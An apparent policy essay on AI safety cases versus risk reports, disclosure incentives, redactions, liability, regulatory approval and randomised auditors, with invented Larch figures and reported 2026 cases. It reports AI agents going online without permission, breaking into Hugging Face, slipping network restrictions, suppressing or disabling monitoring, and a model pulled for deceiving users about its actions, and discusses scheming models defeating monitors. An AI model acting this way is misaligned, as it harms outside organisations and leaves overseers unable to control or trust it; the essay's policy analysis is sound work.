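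Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule in their case. But Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2020) shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as AI developers almost always do.

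### What it costs to look for a flaw

Suppose Larch, the invented company from the sample safety case, has a model with a serious flaw that nobody has found. If Larch looks, it will find the flaw, disclose it and lose, say, $40 million through repairs, delay and embarrassment. If Larch doesn't look and somebody exposes the flaw later, it loses $150 million. If the chance of later exposure is *q*, not looking costs $150*q* million on average, so Larch gains by looking only if *q* exceeds 40/150, or about 27%.

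Larch can't be sure there is a flaw to find. If the search is free, this uncertainty doesn't change the threshold, because it reduces both costs by the same proportion. If the search costs 3 and there is a one-in-five chance of a flaw, then 0.2 × (150*q* − 40) must exceed 3 for the search to be worthwhile, and the threshold rises to about 37%.

Each arrangement changes these numbers. The table uses invented figures and a free search.

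| Arrangement | Cost of finding and disclosing the flaw | Chance of later exposure | Average cost of not looking | Does Larch look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside reviews the safety case | 40 | 20% | 30 | No |
| Larch publishes its case and critics search it | 40 | 35% | 52.5 | Yes |
| Larch publishes, and an admitted flaw also brings lawsuits | 60 | 35% | 52.5 | No |
| A regulator must approve the model and requires the test | 70 | 20% | 80 | Yes |
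| A regulator must approve the model but hasn't thought of the test | 70 | 20% | 30 | No |
| The law protects whistleblowers | 40 | 40% | 60 | Yes |

Publishing the safety case gives critics a chance to find the flaw, so not knowing about it becomes riskier for Larch. But rivals, customers and lawyers also read the published case, so admitting the flaw does Larch more harm. Publication can therefore either increase or reduce testing.

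Under regulatory approval, the cost of admitting a flaw rises to 70 because the admission may delay the release. Skipping a required test also delays the release, which adds 50 to the cost of not looking. If the regulator hasn't thought of the test, Larch has less reason to run it than it would with no review at all. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate. Actual rules give it much less control. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

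Whistleblower protection makes a problem more likely to be exposed if an employee already suspects it. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, so *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. An employee who reported the lie would then be protected. The proposal would help most when a company finds a flaw and hides it, since a company that never looked for flaws may not have lied.

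With the same figures, a duty to disclose can reduce testing. Suppose a clean result would earn Larch 10, the chance of a flaw is one in five, the search costs 5, and the chance of later exposure is only 10%. A flaw that Larch hides then costs it 15 on average, the same as one it never found. If Larch may hide a bad result, searching earns it 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is more than the search costs, so it searches. If Larch must disclose, a bad result costs 40 instead of 15. Searching then earns only 8 − 0.2 × 25 = 3 on average, which is less than the search costs, so Larch doesn't search.

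In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Customers expect compensation, so they don't need information about the risks. Strict liability works badly for catastrophes, because most victims would not be customers and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

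Companies sometimes avoid unwelcome results or delay disclosing them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of frontier AI, describes how people "strategically overlooked" uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height its defences were designed for. TEPCO asked an engineering society to study the question further, and gave the figure to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

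### Arguing for safety or reporting risk

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that public safety cases would make this problem worse. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Leveson made much the same complaint about engineers. Greenblatt adds that an AI company very probably wouldn't stop if it failed to produce a good case, so the people writing the case would be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

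Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. A report should cover incidents, whether the company kept its commitments, what relevant employees think about current and future risks, and which dangers the evidence is too weak to rule out. It need not estimate the risk if it gives readers all the significant evidence for doing so. He also thinks that people disagree so much about AI risk that evidence is more useful to them than one company's argument, and that current safety policies are too vague for compliance with them to prove much.

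Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees, but outside the company's management, would write the report. Other outsiders would review it, ask for more information and publish their own opinion of the risk. Their names would be public and they would have no financial ties to AI companies. Greenblatt suggests they might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. He isn't certain that such people would do better than the employees of companies with strong safety teams, but he thinks it is easier to criticise a company for turning away a particular reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team.

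The full system would be expensive, and he is sympathetic to waiting until AI speeds up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times. If METR's estimate of about 1.9 for research at Anthropic measures roughly the same thing, Anthropic has already passed that point.

#### Who has to prove what

Greenblatt also sets out the main objection to his proposal, which is that companies would no longer bear the burden of proof. Evidence about powerful AI will be sparse, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or choose not to look for it. If a company owes the public a safety case, critics can respond to missing evidence by saying that the company has failed to show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. If it owes only a risk report, the same gap may read as "there's no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like a reason to carry on. For example, if Larch never ran a test, the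 omission would be visible in its safety case but might not be in its risk report.

Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that this would have much effect. He expects companies to write bad safety cases and doesn't expect the public to demand strong action over a badly written document. He also thinks that employees would be less likely to look for signs of danger. As a compromise, developers would announce when they could no longer make a convincing argument for safety. They might also include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticize it.

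The record so far supports part of this. Barrett's team undermined the main premise of DeepMind's scheming case, and there is no public evidence that DeepMind changed its plans for any model as a result. But Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence for a risk report, and METR thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic's staff may have felt pressure to find low risk even though the report didn't require them to argue for safety. METR spotted the problem because it obtained the questionnaire, so the reviewers' access seems to have mattered more than the type of document.

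A reader of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* commented that the incentives change if someone actually evaluates safety cases and can stop the research. Greenblatt's argument is mainly about open review, where a company can publish a bad case and continue. Britain's nuclear regulator could send EDF back to do more work, so EDF had a reason to write a good safety case. Developers seeking approval are at least as tempted to argue that their systems are safe, because more money depends on the answer, but someone who can stop the work reads their argument.

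Another comment was that companies would probably write safety cases for new releases, whereas risk reports can come out at regular intervals and cover models that only employees use.

### What the drug regulator knew

The clearest measurement of what companies leave out of the public literature comes from antidepressant trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the agency's records on 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals. Those records covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

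| The FDA's view of the trial | Number of trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as though positive | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (does not apply) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 51% of the full set positive. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the complete data did. Turner and his colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from companies holding results back and how much from journals rejecting them.

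The FDA could see the missing trials because a company must send it the plan for a trial, including the main outcome, before starting. The company can't then pretend that a failed trial never took place, or quietly replace the outcome with one that came out better. Milgrom's argument depends on the regulator knowing that the information exists, as the FDA does here.

The public did not have this knowledge. The agency's reviews were available in principle, but Turner's team had to get some of them from people who had requested them under freedom of information law. In 2007 Congress required companies to register most trials publicly and post the results. Turner and others repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, a much larger share than before, and the law may have contributed to the increase.

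AI developers could similarly register their main safety tests with a regulator or an assessor in advance, stating what would count as failure. Registration would expose a test that a developer ran and then left out of its safety case, but it would not make a developer run a test. The FDA makes drug companies run trials by refusing to approve drugs without them.

### Confidential reports from pilots

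Journal readers suffered because companies could keep failed trials to themselves. In aviation, confidentiality has brought out information that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

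A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the person for more details. They then remove anything that would identify the person, put the account in a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish the people who filed them. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports.

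NASA keeps the pilot's name secret and publishes the lesson. In the Larch example, doing the same would make it less damaging to admit a flaw, but no less damaging to have someone else expose it. This should always lead developers to look harder for flaws.

The scheme would be harder to copy for AI companies because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Removing OpenAI's name from a report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would not have hidden which company was involved. The scheme might suit individual engineers better. Someone who had misconfigured a sandbox could report it to a body with no power to punish the engineer or the company. Because reporting is voluntary, though, the number of reports would not measure how often such mistakes happen.

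California's experience with OpenAI shows how differently a company behaves towards an office that might sue it. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, wrote in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, his power to subpoena documents got him one important number but little of the detail behind it.

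### Redactions, and who should check them

A reader who sees a blacked-out passage knows that the company withheld something, but not why. The passage could contain an embarrassing test result, a trade secret or instructions that would help an attacker. Because companies have good reasons for some redactions, Milgrom's argument that readers should assume the worst is weaker here. Similarly, outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports no test result ran the test.

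Companies disagree about which disclosures would harm them. xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. It argued that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and posted their summaries, as LawAI, a legal research institute, noted. xAI may have more to lose, but its rivals' compliance is a reason to be sceptical when a company says that even a summary would hurt it.

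Much of a safety case needs no secrets of this kind. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish short summaries of how their staff use unreleased models and give a fuller account to an assessor such as METR. The paper also warns that developers may not want to share stress-test results that show weak safeguards. Reviewers most need these results, but a company has a motive to stretch the definition of a trade secret to cover them.

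Dangerous information needs a different rule because keeping it unpublished is in the public interest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes support for tiered disclosure, in which the public would get general findings and trusted technical bodies would get detailed scenarios and figures, depending on their security clearance or legal role. Participants suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive.

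Larch, for example, could publish that its safety case multiplies the barrier's leak rate by the monitoring software's miss rate, while withholding how its testers staged break-outs. Readers could then see that Larch had treated the two failures as independent, which was the error that made the case fail. Only someone with the full text could check whether the staged break-outs were realistic.

Greenblatt wants companies to publish their redaction policies in advance and to flag any cut that removes information important for judging the risk. Independent reviewers would read the redacted passages and state publicly whether the company had followed its policy and whether the cuts removed key evidence. These are separate questions, because a company can follow its policy exactly and still leave readers with the wrong impression. METR has done part of this at Anthropic, on terms it had to negotiate.

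A company's own staff are poor judges of its redactions, and an assessor that the company can dismiss has some reason to be lenient. A regulator doesn't depend on the company for work, but it may have its own reasons for secrecy, as the White House did when it withheld an unclassified framework. The best arrangement is probably for an assessor that the company can't dismiss to check every redaction, and for a regulator to hold the complete text and settle disputes. Either one could then expose a bad redaction that the other had let through.

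### Admissions in court

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to bar the companies from developing more advanced models, which they argue breaks California's law against unfair business practices and creates a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

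The non-profits rely heavily on the defendants' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on how to prevent harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, two days before the suit, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

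The non-profits allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. A thorough safety case that lists every defeater its author could not answer would be useful evidence for such a claim.

Bonta sued OpenAI four days later and drew on more technical admissions. In October OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta cited both. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

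But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by promising strict control over its tests. A company that had openly described its weak monitoring would have found that charge easier to answer. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its legal exposure, and that voluntary safety standards already carry force in American courts. The lawsuits therefore make both confident promises and admissions risky, and a cautious lawyer might recommend making few of either.

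Developers have also been sued over public commitments to be careful. Customers have brought an antitrust suit against four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, claiming that their agreement to "pace the frontier" is an illegal pact to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

#### What a safe harbour would change

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop thought a safe harbour could encourage developers to report dangers early enough for others to act. They thought that without one, developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

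Under a 2005 US federal law, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't use that analysis as evidence. The patient can still use the medical records. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using the defeaters listed in a safety case as admissions, while still letting them use logs and incident records. A developer that lied or left out a known flaw would lose the protection.

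The scope of the protection can decide whether a developer looks for flaws. In the table, Larch stopped looking for its flaw when publication exposed Larch to lawsuits, because admitting the flaw then cost 60 and not knowing about it cost only 52.5. A safe harbour that brought the cost of admitting it back to 40 would make Larch look again. But if lawmakers also limited what Larch owed for the harm itself, so that a flaw exposed later cost 100 instead of 150, not knowing would cost only 35 on average, and Larch would stop looking again.

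Kierans and colleagues discuss limiting certified developers' liability, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what American nuclear operators pay after an accident. To avoid rewarding ignorance, certification would have to require developers to have run the tests, including ones an outsider chose.

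## Who decides, and who answers for a wrong decision

In September 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its safety cases rested on a false assumption. The company had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On September 20 a research model got past the network restrictions during a search exercise and questioned an outside chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert, but an automatic cut-off failed and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

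OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It decided alone when to stop and when to restart. It had not published the safety case, so no outside critic could have questioned the assumption beforehand.

Under open review, the developer that wrote a bad safety case also decides what to do about it. Other people can only penalize a wrong decision, by taking their business elsewhere, resigning, selling their shares, suing or passing a law. Under regulatory approval, an official decides. A minister can overrule that official, a court can review the decision, and voters can remove the government responsible.

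### What outsiders knew about OpenAI

Outsiders can apply pressure only after they learn that something has gone wrong. In 2026 they usually learned this from OpenAI, some time after the company's staff did.

| What happened | When OpenAI's staff knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents went online without permission | Weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face | Late August, in OpenAI's technical report |
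| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | During the pause | August 18, after the pause had ended |
| A research model reached an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within about a week |
| OpenAI restarted training its most capable models | October 1 | October 23 |

The break-in became public because its victim, Hugging Face, detected an AI agent in its systems and disclosed the attack; OpenAI then investigated and found that its own models were responsible, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* recounts. OpenAI's on-call staff had seen activity at the time and decided that the evaluation could continue. The company later accepted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Singh reported in *OpenAI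 resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of those organisations had presumably not noticed the activity.

OpenAI did make expensive changes. It now trains its frontier models without internet access. AI agents that it set to attack the few services that still had limited connections found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Public embarrassment probably contributed, but a company whose models are attacking other firms also has legal and commercial reasons to stop them.

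OpenAI's own researchers had a more direct effect. In late September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after they raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman described this as a normal decision not to ship a model that would be bad for users. Because OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel the release, the case is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

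### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

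Another change mattered more for safety cases but got less attention. Anthropic had committed to writing an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. GovAI pointed out that the company no longer promises this. Anthropic instead recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at a higher threshold.

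Outsiders could see all of this immediately, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons for it. Fewer had noticed how weak the old promise was, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's researchers wrote that many people had taken the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. The researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

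Others were harsher. thezvi reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by May 26 and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews. Criticism may have helped bring about this added oversight, but Anthropic did not restore the promise.

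### The statement before the share sale

The February change came up again in November as one of the main charges against Anthropic. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of lobbying for rules that suited the company. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and both supporters and opponents of faster AI development, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) observed that the signatories were judging the company's conduct and had not tested its models.

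Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the petition, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. In the largest share sale ever, the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

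The timing makes this a poor test of the statement, because investors normally order new shares before the first day of trading. But Anthropic had already warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, and they still bought. According to the article, this need not be irrational, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while everyone else bears the harm of a catastrophe. The US securities regulator can delay a share sale but can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

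Going public may also make a pause harder. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so it would still owe more than $400 billion if it stopped training. Its main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can still elect a majority of the board.

Employees have tried to apply pressure by leaving. When an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times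 (2026), found that the companies had used his post to advertise their caution to investors.

Critics may also hold back. The Center for AI Safety claims that researchers fear losing grants or jobs if they attack Anthropic, because its leaders built most of the AI safety field and provide nearly all its funding. This accusation comes from an opponent, and more than 1,000 people were willing to sign. But open review depends on a small group of experts, and the share sale will increase the wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away.

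Reputation matters to the company. Amodei answered one critic at length, listing costly choices such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepted that these choices had cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

Courts and elections work more slowly. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until OpenAI had safeguards that a third party approved. Neither that request nor the November lawsuits had stopped any developer by early December. Candidates who support AI regulation did well in the November elections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but the winners can't write any rules until January.

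### If a convincing safety case is out of reach

Ryan Greenblatt, who wants companies to publish risk reports, argued in 2025 that developers probably won't write strong safety cases for the most dangerous models and would proceed without them. He was considering AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work and is built within about four years. A strong safety case would have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps under 0.25%. He put the chance that companies would do this at less than 20%.

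Part of Greenblatt's reasoning concerns theft. Such a safety case would require the model's weights to be secure against the world's best state hackers, which no company has achieved and which would badly slow a company's work. The rest concerns scheming. Even if unusually favorable evidence lowered his estimate that the model was scheming to 3%, the developer would still have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%, for instance by showing that its monitoring would stop even a hostile model. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold cut of this kind would be impossible without making the company uncompetitive.

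AI could speed up the safety research. He calculated that, on optimistic assumptions, the last two years before such a model might yield about six extra years' worth of work. But most of that work would come from AI systems powerful enough to need strong safety cases themselves, because they might sabotage the research.

He also expected companies to continue without the safety case, because waiting for one could take many years and they would fall behind the frontier. He didn't entirely blame them, because a relatively careful developer that stopped would lose the chance to use its best models to reduce the danger from others. He guessed that companies would probably continue even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might stop if they thought the risk exceeded 50%.

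The events of 2026 only partly test Greenblatt's prediction, which is about a delay of years. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for 11 days and abandoned a release, which shows that a leading company will accept a short delay. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause are close to the ones Greenblatt gave.

Under open review, critics could show that a developer's argument fails, but the developer could agree with them and continue anyway. Greenblatt concludes that researchers should favour tests that would produce clear evidence of danger, since a test that matters only when its result is reassuring won't change anyone's behaviour. He also suggests that a company could bind itself better by telling its employees exactly when it would stop and asking them to hold it to that.

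Regulatory approval would ease the competitive problem, because every developer under the same authority would have to wait, and a pause does a company less damage if its rivals must pause too. GovAI made a similar point about Anthropic, writing that a company that blames a collective action problem for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation. But developers in other countries would not have to wait, and an official would face the same shortage of evidence. If nobody can show that the risk is below 0.25%, the official must either refuse everyone for years or accept a weaker case, perhaps one that puts the risk at 5%. At least someone answerable to the public would then have decided how much risk to accept.

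### How an official can be held to account

A case from American drug regulation shows how checks on an official can work. In December 2011 the head of the FDA, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step was safe to sell without prescription to buyers of any age. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her. In April 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius's decision was political and ordered the agency to remove the age limits. The correction took 16 months, but it was possible because Hamburg had stated her view publicly and the law specified what the agency was supposed to consider.

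The American review of AI models has neither feature, since the White House keeps its criteria secret and has reportedly asked CAISSI to report to it informally. Thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2* notes that in July Sriram Krishnan, the president's departing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing under Trump even though the government had just stalled two models. A developer that loses out has little to appeal against, and a citizen who thinks officials were too lenient has even less. Anthropic's draft bill, at the other extreme, would require a judge's order before the government could halt a model.

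People who suffer harm can rarely win damages from a regulator. American law protects officials' policy judgments from such claims, and the Supreme Court explained the limits of that protection in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without first receiving test data that its own rules required. The court let the lawsuit proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a fixed requirement. An official who reads a safety case judges almost every step, so a victim would find it hard to sue over a wrongly accepted one. Fixed duties, such as obtaining the unredacted text and a second team's test results, would give a court something to check.

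### Capture, blame and liability

Regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that federal offshore inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

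AI regulators would be at risk of industry influence even without gifts, because they would hire from the few companies they regulate and depend on them for information. Industry can also write the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and a regulator short of specialists may adopt the standards it produces.

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, some for promoting regulation and others for weakening it. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused the company in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would benefit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought its leaders' fears were sincere. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Both accusations could be partly right, since a company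 can sincerely want regulation and still push for rules that fit its own practices. Anthropic says it has called for regulation for years.

An official's incentives also differ from the public's, because the public rarely blames officials when it misses out on a benefit. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin in 1982, recalled that his supervisor didn't want to sign an early approval because it would look bad if anything went wrong.

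A made-up example shows how much a decision can depend on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. Suppose a new model would do 100 units of good if it is safe and 1,000 units of harm if it is not. The public gains on average if the chance of harm is below about 9%. A developer that earns 50 from a safe model and can lose at most 200 before going bankrupt will release the model at any risk up to 20%. An official who gets credit for only 10 units of the good and blame for all the harm will refuse it at any risk above 1%.

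AI officials won't necessarily be that cautious. Krishnan worried in July that holding models back for several weeks would hurt American innovation, and an official who hears that from the White House may feel more pressure to approve than to refuse.

Approval can also protect a company from lawsuits by people its product harms. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's lawsuit over a catheter that had burst during a heart procedure, because the device had passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a musician who lost an arm after being given an approved drug to sue over the drug's warning label. Congress had written a clause overriding conflicting state requirements for medical devices but no equivalent for prescription drugs. Legislators can therefore require approval for AI models and still leave developers fully liable,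 but they have to say so explicitly.

### One licensing body or binding standards

Dean Ball opposes licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, arguing that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to understand. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on whoever holds the power to license, which he considers too much power over such a basic technology. He would instead have the federal government adopt transparency rules like California's and pay for specialised tests of national security risks, while private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research check developers' claims.

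Ball's point about scope is strongest against an agency that licenses AI in general and weaker against a body that examines only a few catastrophic risks from a handful of developers. His concern about political pressure is harder to answer, and the administration's conduct since June supports it. But the private verifiers he proposes could only report what they found. If a developer disagreed with them, someone would still have to decide whether the model went ahead.

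On September 16, a coalition of 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). They asked for mandatory standards that the government writes and can enforce, compulsory independent audits, and no weakening of stronger state laws. They argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards, because companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. They cited the summer's incidents, saying the companies had not been fully open about them.

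Signing the letter did not outright contradict the proposal Kokotajlo had made with Ball in 2024, because a government can write binding standards and punish violations afterwards without approving each model in advance. But unlike publication alone, the signatories' demand does reduce the developer's freedom to decide what counts as safe enough. Preserving state laws would also partly address Ball's concern about concentrated power, since states could still act if a federal agency were captured.

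### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Ball and the coalition both rely on independent assessors, who face a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how to remove that conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed three things together:

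- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the technicians'.

Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making them up. Under the new system, in which plants didn't choose and pay their auditors, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one.

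Average pollution in the reformed group then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the plants received the changes as a package, the experiment doesn't show exactly how much each change contributed.

A state or federal authority could apply the same package to AI. It could charge developers a fee, pay assessors from the pooled fees, assign them at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests on the same version of the model. Because there are few qualified assessors, a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again, but it still couldn't dismiss a strict one. California's November recommendations call for the state to consider assigning auditors, which would mean developers no longer choose their own. METR's access to Anthropic still depends on an agreement between the two.

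Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat because competent assessors can disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing, whereas two technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. An authority could have a second team check whether the assessor ran the tests properly and reported every result, but it would have to accept honest disagreement about the conclusion. Paying assessors from a central fund also moves the conflict of interest to the authority that runs the fund, which matters if that authority is under pressure to get models released.

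Gujarat's plants had another reason to respond to honest reports. The pollution board could close a plant or have its electricity and water cut off, but it generally reserved those penalties for extreme violations. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear once their auditors reported accurately.

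## How long review takes and what delay costs

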